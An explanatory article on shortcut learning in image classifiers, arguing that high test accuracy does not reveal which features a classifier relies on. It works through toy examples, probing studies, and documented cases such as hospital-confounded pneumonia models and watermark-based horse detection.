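# Does high test accuracy reveal what an image classifier bases its decisions on?

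## Test accuracy and the decision basis of a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". The usual measure of its quality is accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly. On easy datasets, accuracy is now close to perfect. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) puts the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87% on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits that was for some years a standard test for new methods.

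High test accuracy does not by itself show how a classifier works. A program that names nearly every digit correctly may have learned the shapes of the digits, or it may rely on something else entirely, and its accuracy can be the same either way. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how a classifier produces a label and what a test measures.

### From pixels to a label

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network (CNN), for many years the standard kind of image classifier, turns these numbers into a label through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the picture. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The results form a new grid, with high values wherever the picture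 matches the filter's pattern. One filter might give high values at vertical edges. Another, with positive weights for red and negative for blue, gives high values wherever the picture is red.

The network then replaces negative values with zero, an operation known as ReLU: ReLU(a) = max(a, 0). Pooling layers shrink the grids, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Later layers apply their own filters to the output of earlier ones, so the numbers deep in the network depend on larger areas of the picture and on more complicated patterns. The last layer produces one score a_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

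p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_l exp(a_l)

The class with the largest p_k is the network's answer.

The network's weights, including those in its filters, start out random and are learned during training. The computer runs labelled pictures through the network and calculates a loss for each one, typically the cross-entropy −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. The loss is large when this probability is low. Backpropagation calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and the computer repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the correct label and the network's output, not on which part of the picture produced that output. Two networks that give the same probabilities for the same pictures therefore have the same loss, however differently they arrive at those probabilities.

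### What accuracy on held-out images measures

A large network can memorise its training pictures, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it will classify new ones. Researchers therefore train on one part of their data, the training set, and measure accuracy on the rest, the test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The split is usually random, so both parts come from the same source and share the same correlations. Such a test set is called "in-distribution".

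The test estimates the expected error, which is how often the classifier would be wrong over everything that the source could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the error on the test set is a good estimate of the expected error. The test images must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. When these conditions hold, the estimate can be very precise. For example, a classifier that makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images has, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3 in 10,000.

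That guarantee covers only images from the same source as the test images, and that source can be narrow. Researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, by imitating the original collection procedure. Models did about 11–14% worse on the new pictures, which the researchers attributed to subtle differences in how they had gathered them.

Freiesleben and Zezulka propose a schema for any stronger conclusion: M(F) ∧ A → I. The measured performance M(F) of a set of models supports the inference I only together with additional assumptions A. "This classifier recognises digits by their shape" is a stronger conclusion of this kind, so anyone who draws it from test accuracy has to supply such assumptions.

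### Red circles and blue squares

Suppose every picture in a dataset shows either a red circle (class 1) or a blue square (class 2) on a grey background. The size and position of the shapes vary at random, in the same way for both classes. A network trains on some of these pictures and then labels 10,000 held-out ones without a mistake. Has it learned to tell circles from squares, as its designers intended?

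A *feature* is a property of the image that could help predict the label, such as a shape, a colour, a texture, a background or a watermark. (Engineers also use the word for numbers inside a network, but not here.) The *intended feature* is the one the designers want the classifier to use, in this case shape. A classifier *relies* on a feature if changing only that feature changes its output. Its *decision basis is* the set of features it relies on.

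Experiments can measure reliance in this sense. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines the importance of a component S of an image x as f(x) − f(x∖S), where f is the model's output and x∖S is the same image with the component altered. The same subtraction works for a feature such as colour. If a network gives a red circle a probability of 0.98 for class 1, and 0.03 after the circle is repainted blue, the difference is 0.95 and the network relies heavily on colour. A fall from 0.98 to 0.90 would also count as reliance, although the label stays the same.

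Three simple rules fit the toy dataset:

| Picture | In the dataset? | "Red means class 1" | "Circle means class 1" | "Red or circle means class 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red square | Never | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue circle | Never | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All of them score 100%. The rule in the last column shows why one picture is not enough to establish a decision basis. This rule relies on both colour and shape, because changing either one in a picture of a blue square flips its output. But a red circle stays in class 1 whether it is repainted or turned into a square, so testing only that picture might suggest that the rule relies on neither.

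### Contained, encoded, relied on

Three claims about an image feature are easy to confuse: that it carries information about the label, that the network encodes it, and that the network's output depends on it.

Whether an image contains information about its class depends only on the images and their labels, not on any network. In the toy dataset, both colour and shape identify the class perfectly. A network encodes a feature if someone could work out that feature from the network's activations, which are its internal numbers. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small separate classifier that they train to predict the feature from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it does not show that the model depends on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, states this limit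 explicitly.

A network can encode a feature that its decisions do not depend on. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours and ran them through two CNNs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, whose weights were still random. Probes recovered the colour perfectly from the upper layers of both. Neither network had been trained, so the colour information was a by-product of passing pixels through random filters.

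Trained networks can also encode a feature that their answers mostly don't follow. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. When a network's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 37.5% of the time for AlexNet and 28.4% for ResNet-50. Yet probes on late convolutional layers identified the shape correctly in 77.9% of cases for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, where guessing would give 6.25%. In AlexNet, shape was easier to recover than texture, even though the network's answers mostly followed texture.

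Even perfect test accuracy does not reveal what a classifier bases its decisions on. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches, to count objects. It reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images. In its final layers, probes could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but the answer did not change when the researchers replaced those patches' activations with ones from a picture with a different count. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but the swaps changed the answer. A probe can therefore succeed where the activations do not affect the answer and fail where they do. The study tested one model on one artificial task, so it does not show how common this mismatch is.

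As a remedy, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. The definition of reliance applies the same idea to the image.

### The inference from accuracy to reliance

The reasoning that leads from a test score to a decision basis has two premises and a conclusion:

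1. The classifier is accurate on new images from the source.
2. Only a classifier that relies on the intended feature could be that accurate on those images.
3. Therefore, the classifier relies on the intended feature.

The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion is too. A test set gives good evidence for premise 1. The problem is premise 2, which tends to go unstated.

Premise 2 is a claim about every possible classifier, so its truth depends on how the features and labels go together in the images, not on the classifier under test. It is false for the red circles and blue squares, because the rule "red means class 1" is perfectly accurate and ignores shape. One can show this without training or inspecting any network. If the designers keep the same classifier but recolour the dataset so that half the circles and half the squares are red, the colour rule's accuracy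 drops to 50%, which removes one objection to premise 2.

More test images from the same source cannot distinguish between the three rules in the table, because the rules disagree only about red squares and blue circles, which the source never produces. Increasing the test set from ten thousand images to ten million would lower the bound on the error rate from 0.03% to 0.00003%, but the colour rule and the shape rule would still be equally accurate.

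Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple non-convolutional network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners, so the classes could be separated by location as well as by shape or the number of white pixels. The network did very well on new pictures of the same sort, but fell to random guessing once the researchers broke the link between location and class. They use the term "same strategy assumption" for the mistake of supposing that, because people recognise objects by shape, a machine that matches their performance must do so too.

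Premise 2 can also fail when researchers have worked hard to make it true. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network could tell closed outlines from open ones. They expected the task to require following a line over a long distance, and they gave both classes similar outlines and similar distracting lines. ResNet-50 scored 99.95%. But a second network, which could only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels from images of 256 by 256, got close to 90%. A short segment with a free end often marked an open outline, because all the distracting lines had longer segments. ResNet-50's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or width of the lines. It remains unclear what ResNet-50 relied on. It correctly classified some images that the patch-based network got wrong, so it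 probably did not depend heavily on the same clue. Funke and colleagues accept that its failures do not prove it had not learned to recognise closed outlines at all.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) draw the inference openly in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* and give a reason for premise 2. They placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Their networks reached about 99% test accuracy, which the researchers take to indicate that the shape in the foreground, and no artefact of the background, determines the classification. This conclusion depends on the design of the dataset as well as the score. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not appear in training, so a classifier that used only the background would be right about one time in six. The 99% accuracy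 therefore shows that the networks get their information from the figure. The control on backgrounds does not show whether they respond to its whole outline or only to corners and curved edges.

### Why the decision basis matters

The basis of a classifier's decisions matters in practice because it affects how the classifier behaves on unfamiliar images. Two networks that both scored 100% on the toy dataset may classify a red square differently, one as class 1 and the other as class 2. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the test images but fails once an unintended correlation is gone. *When more precision is worse* (2026) gives the example of a railway system meant to flag pictures of people dangerously close to the tracks. If all the dangerous pictures in its training data come from the same location, the system may learn the location, and it would then be useless at a station where that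 association does not hold.

In medicine the problem is harder to notice. Models for chest X-rays and skin lesions have relied heavily on artefacts of their datasets instead of clinically relevant features, according to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025). A doctor looking at the same images may be unable to detect this because, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out, the cues in medical images are not always easy for people to see. High accuracy at the hospital that supplied the data is a reason to trust the model on more patients from that hospital, but trusting it at a second hospital with different scanners and labelling habits requires further argument.

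Inferring a model's decision basis from its accuracy can also lead researchers to misjudge explanations of its predictions. An attribution map scores each pixel by how much it mattered to a prediction, so to check whether the map is correct, researchers need to know what the model relied on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn against confusing the features responsible for the true label with the features that influence the model's prediction. The two are easy to confuse when a model is accurate, because its predictions match the true labels. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on them learns to rely on the cross, so a map that highlights the cross is correct. A researcher who took the model's high accuracy as proof that it had found the tumours would wrongly mark that map as an error.

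## Shortcuts: accurate classifiers that use unintended features

An X-ray model that relies on a small cross instead of the tumour has learned a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues define the term by narrowing down all possible decision rules.

Most rules that a program could use to classify pictures fail even on the training pictures. For example, a program that has to tell stars from moons could answer "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel, but moons contain white pixels too. Of the rules that classify the training pictures correctly, some also work on new pictures from the same source, and a few of those keep working when researchers alter the source, for instance by moving the shapes or changing their size. A shortcut works on the training pictures and on new pictures from the same source but fails on the altered ones, while the intended rule works on all three.

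Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to distinguish colours disappeared once the researchers controlled for odour.

### Overfitting, leakage and adversarial noise

An overfitted classifier has memorised details specific to its training pictures. On the toy dataset of red circles and blue squares, it might store the exact position of every training circle. New pictures have circles in other positions, so the classifier is less accurate on the in-distribution test set.

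Leakage occurs when test pictures, or near-copies of them, get into the training set. If a hospital's archive holds several scans of each patient, a random split can put the same person on both sides. A classifier that has memorised patients will then do well on the test set and badly on new patients from the same hospital. A shortcut survives even a perfectly clean split:

| What the classifier has learned | Training images | Test set | Fresh images from the same source | Images without the correlation |
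|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the training images | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Details of leaked test images | High | High | Low | Low |
| A shortcut | High | High | High | Low |
| The intended feature | High | High | High | High |

Sensitivity to adversarial noise is a different problem from relying on shortcuts, and it can occur in any row of the table. An attacker calculates a tiny change to the pixels, often invisible to people, that flips a network's output. A shortcut fails on ordinary pictures with no attacker involved, and the change that exposes it can be as obvious as painting a circle blue. The two problems overlap somewhat, because a few patterns that people can barely see help to predict the label, and Geirhos and colleagues count these among the subtler shortcut features.

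### A formal definition

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, point out that researchers use at least three definitions of a shortcut. Some call a feature a shortcut if it gives high accuracy on in-distribution images but fails when the distribution changes, some if its correlation with the label is not causal, and some if adversarial noise can easily disturb it. Li and colleagues think that under all three definitions, a shortcut is easy to learn, and a network that learned only the shortcut would not have solved the task.

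Their own definition compares two features, such as colour and shape, over pairs of pictures. Take all the pairs that differ in colour but have the same shape. For each pair, let same(f) be 1 if the classifier f gives both pictures the same label and 0 if it does not, and let same(Y) be the equivalent for the correct labels. Then

S_colour = average of [same(f) − same(Y)]

S_shape is the same average over pairs that differ in shape but not colour. Colour is a shortcut relative to shape if S_colour < S_shape. The shortcut bias is (S_shape − S_colour)/2, which runs from 0 to 1.

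Suppose the designers of the toy dataset add red squares and blue circles, in equal numbers, and label everything by shape. A red circle and a blue circle now belong to the same class, so same(Y) is 1. The rule "red means class 1" separates them, so same(f) is 0 and the difference is −1. The three rules from the toy dataset come out as follows:

| Rule | S_colour | S_shape | Shortcut bias |
|---|---|---|---|
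| "Red means class 1" | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Red or circle means class 1" | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Circle means class 1" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Geirhos and colleagues' definition classifies each rule as a shortcut or not. This definition gives a number instead, so a classifier that uses both features can score halfway between classifiers that use only one. In the original toy dataset, however, any two pictures that differ in colour also differ in shape, so there are no pairs to average over and the bias is undefined.

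Li and colleagues also prove that if a feature matches the correct labels perfectly and a classifier is right on some pictures but not all, then some shortcut relative to that feature must exist. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because a "feature" here can be almost any property of the picture that takes as many values as there are classes. It need not be one that a person would recognise, such as a colour or a watermark.

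### The pneumonia classifier and the hospital

Researchers found the best-documented shortcuts before 2025, in models that are now old, by different methods. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did it by testing models on scans from another hospital. They trained CNNs on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia higher than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

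The network trained on scans from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on scans from a third source, in Indiana. The researchers had kept all scans from each NIH or Mount Sinai patient on one side of the train-test split, so leakage does not explain the gap. The Indiana figure is rough because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia.

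Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from NIH, the two training hospitals. As a result, about nine in ten scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about one in five of those without. Ranking the scans only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above NIH, gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues then trained a separate CNN to identify the hospital each scan came from, and it was correct on more than 99.9% of scans from each of the two hospitals. This showed that the scans contain information identifying the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model relied on it. Geirhos and colleagues go beyond this result when they attribute the near-perfect recognition to the pneumonia model itself.

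Two other results make it likely that the network relied on which hospital an image came from. When the researchers tested the jointly trained network on one hospital at a time, so that knowing the hospital was no help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. They also assembled new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test set. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on the internal test set but no better in Indiana. The researchers could not identify everything else that differed between the hospitals.

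### The horse classifier and the watermark

In the horse case, the evidence came from a heat map. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares a CNN with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises the statistics of small patches and draws a linear boundary between the classes. The comparison used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above those without, was 81.60% for the CNN and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

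The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels as relevance scores. The CNN's highest scores fell on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags, because people rarely look through a whole dataset.

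A heat map alone would be weak evidence, so the researchers also edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's output for "horse" but left the CNN's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its master's reactions.

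The tag cannot account for the whole score, because four in five horse pictures lack it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heat maps for horses by similarity, they found four patterns. Two centred on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. The third centred on a horse with its rider, and the fourth on hurdles and other riding equipment. A classifier can therefore base its decisions on different features in different pictures, even within one class.

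The CNN also used a shortcut. The researchers had padded photographs to make them square by repeating the pixels at the border, which usually added plain blue strips to aeroplane pictures. Grouping the heat maps showed that the CNN relied partly on these strips to recognise aeroplanes, which looking at the maps one by one had not revealed. Changing the padding strongly affected the CNN's output.

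*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), an earlier comparison of the same two classifiers, shows that a shortcut can be a natural part of the scene. The Fisher vector classifier was only about six points behind the CNN on boats (70.88% against 77.20%), but its heat maps centred on the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues later gave both classifiers a picture of a shipwreck on land. The CNN still found evidence for a boat in the wreck's outline, but the Fisher vector classifier found strong evidence against one and labelled the picture "aeroplane".

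### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling set out to produce a shortcut in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (December 2024). They trained ResNet18 networks, which are fairly small CNNs, to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans. They used over 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (Popular Science, *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*). The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (Medical Independent, 2025).

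In the other two cases, researchers started with a successful model and looked for a flaw. Here, they chose a task for which they thought no medically meaningful feature existed, so any success had to come from something else. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* names differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers as likely sources of that success. According to Hill, the problem goes beyond clues to race or gender: the network could even learn the year in which an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove such clues helped only slightly, because a network that could no longer use one clue would learn another it had previously ignored.

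This result shows that a CNN can extract weak, scattered correlations that nobody deliberately put in the data and few people would think to look for. The AUC was only 0.73, however, so this is not an example of a shortcut producing near-100% accuracy.

All of these discoveries depended on having the right test, whether a third hospital, a telling heat map or an absurd task. *Mask of Truth* describes how easily a test can find nothing. The study covered parts of medical images and measured how well CNNs still classified them. On chest X-rays, the results gave strong evidence of shortcuts. On photographs of the eye used to detect glaucoma, the performance figures showed no sign of shortcuts, but the paper warns that a model can look at the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it.

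### Is a shortcut a fault?

A classifier that recognises horses by a tag in the image has learned what its training rewarded. One could therefore object that calling this a "shortcut" means only that the designers wanted the classifier to use other features, not that the classifier is defective.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a network cannot infer it from data that several rules fit equally well. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) makes the same point about a neural network trained to flag horses as anomalies, which responded to the watermark as well as to fences and bars. Those features separated the training pictures well, and nothing in the training indicated that they would be unwanted later.

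The formal definition also depends on the designers' purpose. It requires a correct label for a red square, but the toy dataset contains no red squares, so somebody has to choose that label. If the designers want to sort by colour, the shortcut bias of "red means class 1" drops from 1 to 0 and shape becomes the potential shortcut. Departing from what people do is not always a fault. Bach and colleagues think it makes perfect sense for a classifier to recognise trains partly by their tracks, and Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people.

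But the objection does not address what the classifier relies on. The designers' purpose doesn't affect whether the classifier's output changes when somebody cuts off the tag, only whether that matters.

Scans from Mount Sinai were more likely to show pneumonia, so it was reasonable for the pneumonia network to use the hospital when ranking scans from both hospitals in a single list. But knowing the hospital doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which of her own patients have pneumonia, so the relevant AUC for her is 0.805, not 0.931.

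### Predictivity and availability

When several features predict the label, the one that lowers the loss first has an advantage, which partly explains why a network comes to rely on it more than the others. With softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the correct class is p_y − 1, where p_y is the probability the network gives to that class. The derivative is −0.5 at p_y = 0.5 and −0.02 at p_y = 0.98. If colour alone raises p_y from 0.5 to 0.98, the derivative for each picture shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its starting size, which leaves little gradient for learning shape.

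*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature that affect whether a network relies on it. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Colour and shape are equally predictive in the toy dataset, but they may not be equally available.

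The researchers generated artificial data so that they could vary the two properties independently. Each example has a label y, either −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the "core" feature, which is more predictive. They drew these numbers from overlapping bell curves centred on yμ_s and yμ_c. The sign of each number predicts the label, and it is right more often when the centres are further from zero. With a standard deviation of 1, a centre of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9.

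The network never receives z_s and z_c directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut feature louder in the input, and so more available, without changing how well it predicts the label.

After training, the researchers tested each network on a 30-by-30 grid of combinations of z_s and z_c, including many in which the two features point to different labels. They measured how closely the network's answers followed the sign of z_s and subtracted how closely they followed the sign of z_c. The result, which they call reliance, lies between −1 and +1. Some reliance on the less predictive feature can be sensible, because it still carries information. They therefore also calculated the reliance of the statistically best classifier for the same data, and defined

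shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured the more available feature even if it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with ReLU or another nonlinear activation function than in linear ones.

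Hermann and colleagues also derived part of this mathematically for very wide two-layer networks. A linear network has no bias towards available features. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of availability and μ, so when two features are equally predictive, it always favours the more available one. The proof relies on several approximations and covers fully connected networks, not CNNs.

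The evidence for CNNs is experimental. The researchers drew pictures of a circle and a square, with each shape's colour depending on one of the hidden numbers, and used size as the measure of availability. ResNet-18 was biased towards the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive than the other's. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 while raising the background's. The network's accuracy on birds with a mismatched background fell much more than the best possible classifier's would have. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or taking away its colour each raised accuracy on these birds, so a shortcut can be weakened without changing how well it predicts the label.

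### Which feature a network comes to use

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested a case very close to the red circles and blue squares. Their pictures showed simple figures of varying colour, shape, size and orientation on a black background. In the training pictures, all four features varied together across three classes, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. The test pictures contained every combination of the features. If a network uses only colour, its predictions will match the colour in 100% of the test pictures and each of the other features in 33.3%, the rate expected from guessing.

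The networks relied far more on colour than on any other feature. The researchers trained a fully connected network, a CNN (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, ten times each from different random weights, and the predictions of all three matched those based on colour alone for nearly 100% of the pictures. ResNet20 depended on colour somewhat less than the others and also used size, shape and orientation a little, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks used size instead. This suggests that an ordinary network trained on red circles and blue squares would probably rely on colour.

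Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by complexity. They looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each feature with less than 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation was still out of reach at 273,000. Earlier theoretical work suggests that if one picks a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function f is at most about

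2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of the function and a and b are constants. Simple functions therefore take up far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones, and training is more likely to end in one of them. This tendency is known as *simplicity bias*. It is also a leading explanation of why large networks do well on new images at all, so the same tendency may produce both good generalisation and shortcuts.

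The researchers tested the idea on networks that already used shape, size or orientation. They disturbed the networks' weights and trained them again on the original pictures. With larger disturbances, these networks shifted towards using colour. Networks that already used colour kept using it even after large disturbances.

A classifier can rely on an easy pattern even when it fills only a small part of the image. In *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) made pictures with cellular automata, which are rules that calculate each row of pixels from the row above. A CNN had to distinguish these pictures from copies with the same pixels in shuffled order. The researchers adjusted the difficulty by changing how many neighbouring pixels and how many pixel values a rule involved. They then shuffled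 the pixels outside a central square. With easy rules, GoogleNet lost almost no performance until the square had nearly vanished, whereas with harder rules its performance declined steadily as the square shrank.

In a second experiment, Lei and colleagues put two patterns of different difficulty side by side in each image, split either half and half or 80 to 20. GoogleNet generally did about as well as with the easier pattern alone, regardless of that pattern's position or share of the image. The exception was two patterns of similar, intermediate difficulty, where it did worse. Lei and colleagues conclude that CNNs tend to use the simplest strongly predictive pattern. They suggest this may be one reason CNNs often rely on texture, which involves few pixels, rather than shape. Their evidence is indirect, however, because they inferred which pattern the network used from its performance and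 did not test the effect of changing only one pattern.

This result is compatible with the finding that ResNet-18 favours the larger of two shapes. Hermann and colleagues used the colour of a plain shape for both features, so the two were equally complex and size could decide which one the network favoured. In the cellular-automaton pictures, the features differed in complexity, often greatly, and this seems to have mattered more than area.

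Li and colleagues trained a network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with the digits' colour, red or green, as a shortcut, and tracked which feature dominated during training. The network learned colour very quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. On the toy dataset nothing would force such a change, because colour alone classifies every training picture correctly. Adding random noise to the pictures made the network rely more on colour. Using smaller batches, so that each weight update averaged over fewer pictures, made it rely less on colour. Reliance on a shortcut can thus depend on training settings as well as on the data.

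### Shortcuts in newer architectures

Vision transformers, which have replaced CNNs in many uses, also learn shortcuts, and in some tests they are more prone to them than CNNs are. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added a 4-by-4-pixel white square to the images in four benchmark datasets, in a different place for each class. They trained CNNs, fully connected networks and vision transformers on these images, then tested them on images with and without the square. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the square and fell sharply without it, most for transformers with positional encodings and least for CNNs.

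Positional encodings are numbers that a transformer adds to each patch of an image to mark its position. Without them, it processes the patches as an unordered set. The transformers that Suhail and colleagues trained without encodings did almost as well as the CNNs, which fits this explanation, since such networks have little information about where the square is. The paper's abstract describes transformers without encodings as the most susceptible, but the results and conclusion suggest otherwise.

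Many CNNs can also pick up location, both from the padding at the edges of the picture and from final layers that give each position its own weights. Geirhos and colleagues had remarked that a convolutional network could not have used location to separate their stars from moons, because it applies the same filters everywhere. That reasoning holds for a convolutional layer in isolation.

Suhail and colleagues also found that higher learning rates, which mean larger adjustments to the weights, led to more reliance on the square. This is hard to reconcile with the result on batch size, because smaller batches also make training noisier but reduced reliance on a shortcut. The two studies used different shortcuts and different data, so it is not clear which settings protect against shortcuts in general.

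A network may also use several shortcuts at once. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, examined CNNs and vision transformers on five datasets of faces, birds, chest X-rays, tissue samples and skin lesions. For each image, they compared the attribution map of the model under study with the maps of two other models. The first predicted the attribute suspected of being a shortcut, such as a demographic group, and the second predicted the intended label but was trained on data in which that attribute was roughly balanced. They counted a region as evidence of a shortcut if it mattered to both the model under study and the attribute model, beyond what the balanced model's map could explain.

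The researchers grouped the images by these regions and found several distinct patterns within a single dataset, with different error rates. Averaging over the dataset would have combined them into one. The method can only find shortcuts linked to an attribute that somebody already suspects and has labelled, and it relies on accurate attribution maps. But the result matches what Lapuschkin and colleagues found for horses, which is that finding one shortcut does not rule out others.

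## Equally accurate classifiers that rely on different features

The toy dataset contains no red squares or blue circles, so a rule can put them in either class and still score 100%. If a rule uses only colour and shape, there are exactly four possibilities, one more than the three already described:

| What counts as class 1 | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle | Accuracy on the original images |
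|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| Red or circle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Red and circle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The number of perfect rules grows very quickly with the number of redundant features. Suppose the circles were also always on the left and the squares always on the right. Three features with two values each make eight combinations. The dataset contains only two of them, and a perfect rule can assign either class to each of the other six. There are therefore 2⁶ = 64 perfect rules. With a fourth redundant feature, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384.

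Testing on the missing pictures helps, but classifiers that use different rules can still have the same overall accuracy. On a shifted test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of picture, labelled by shape, the colour rule scores 50% and the shape rule 100%. "Red or circle" and "red and circle" both score 75%, although they disagree about every red square and every blue circle. Telling them apart requires measuring accuracy separately for each kind of picture.

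### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the set of near-best models as

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε }

Here F is a class of models, such as every possible setting of the weights in one network design. L is the expected loss, ε is the tolerance and f_ref is the reference model. The ideal reference is the best model in F, but nobody knows which one that is, so researchers use a good model they already have. The resulting set still contains every model in F whose expected loss is within ε of the best model's.

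With the error rate as the loss, a reference model that is 99.8% accurate and an ε of 0.005, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that is at least 99.3% accurate. On the toy dataset, all four rules belong to the Rashomon set even when ε is zero.

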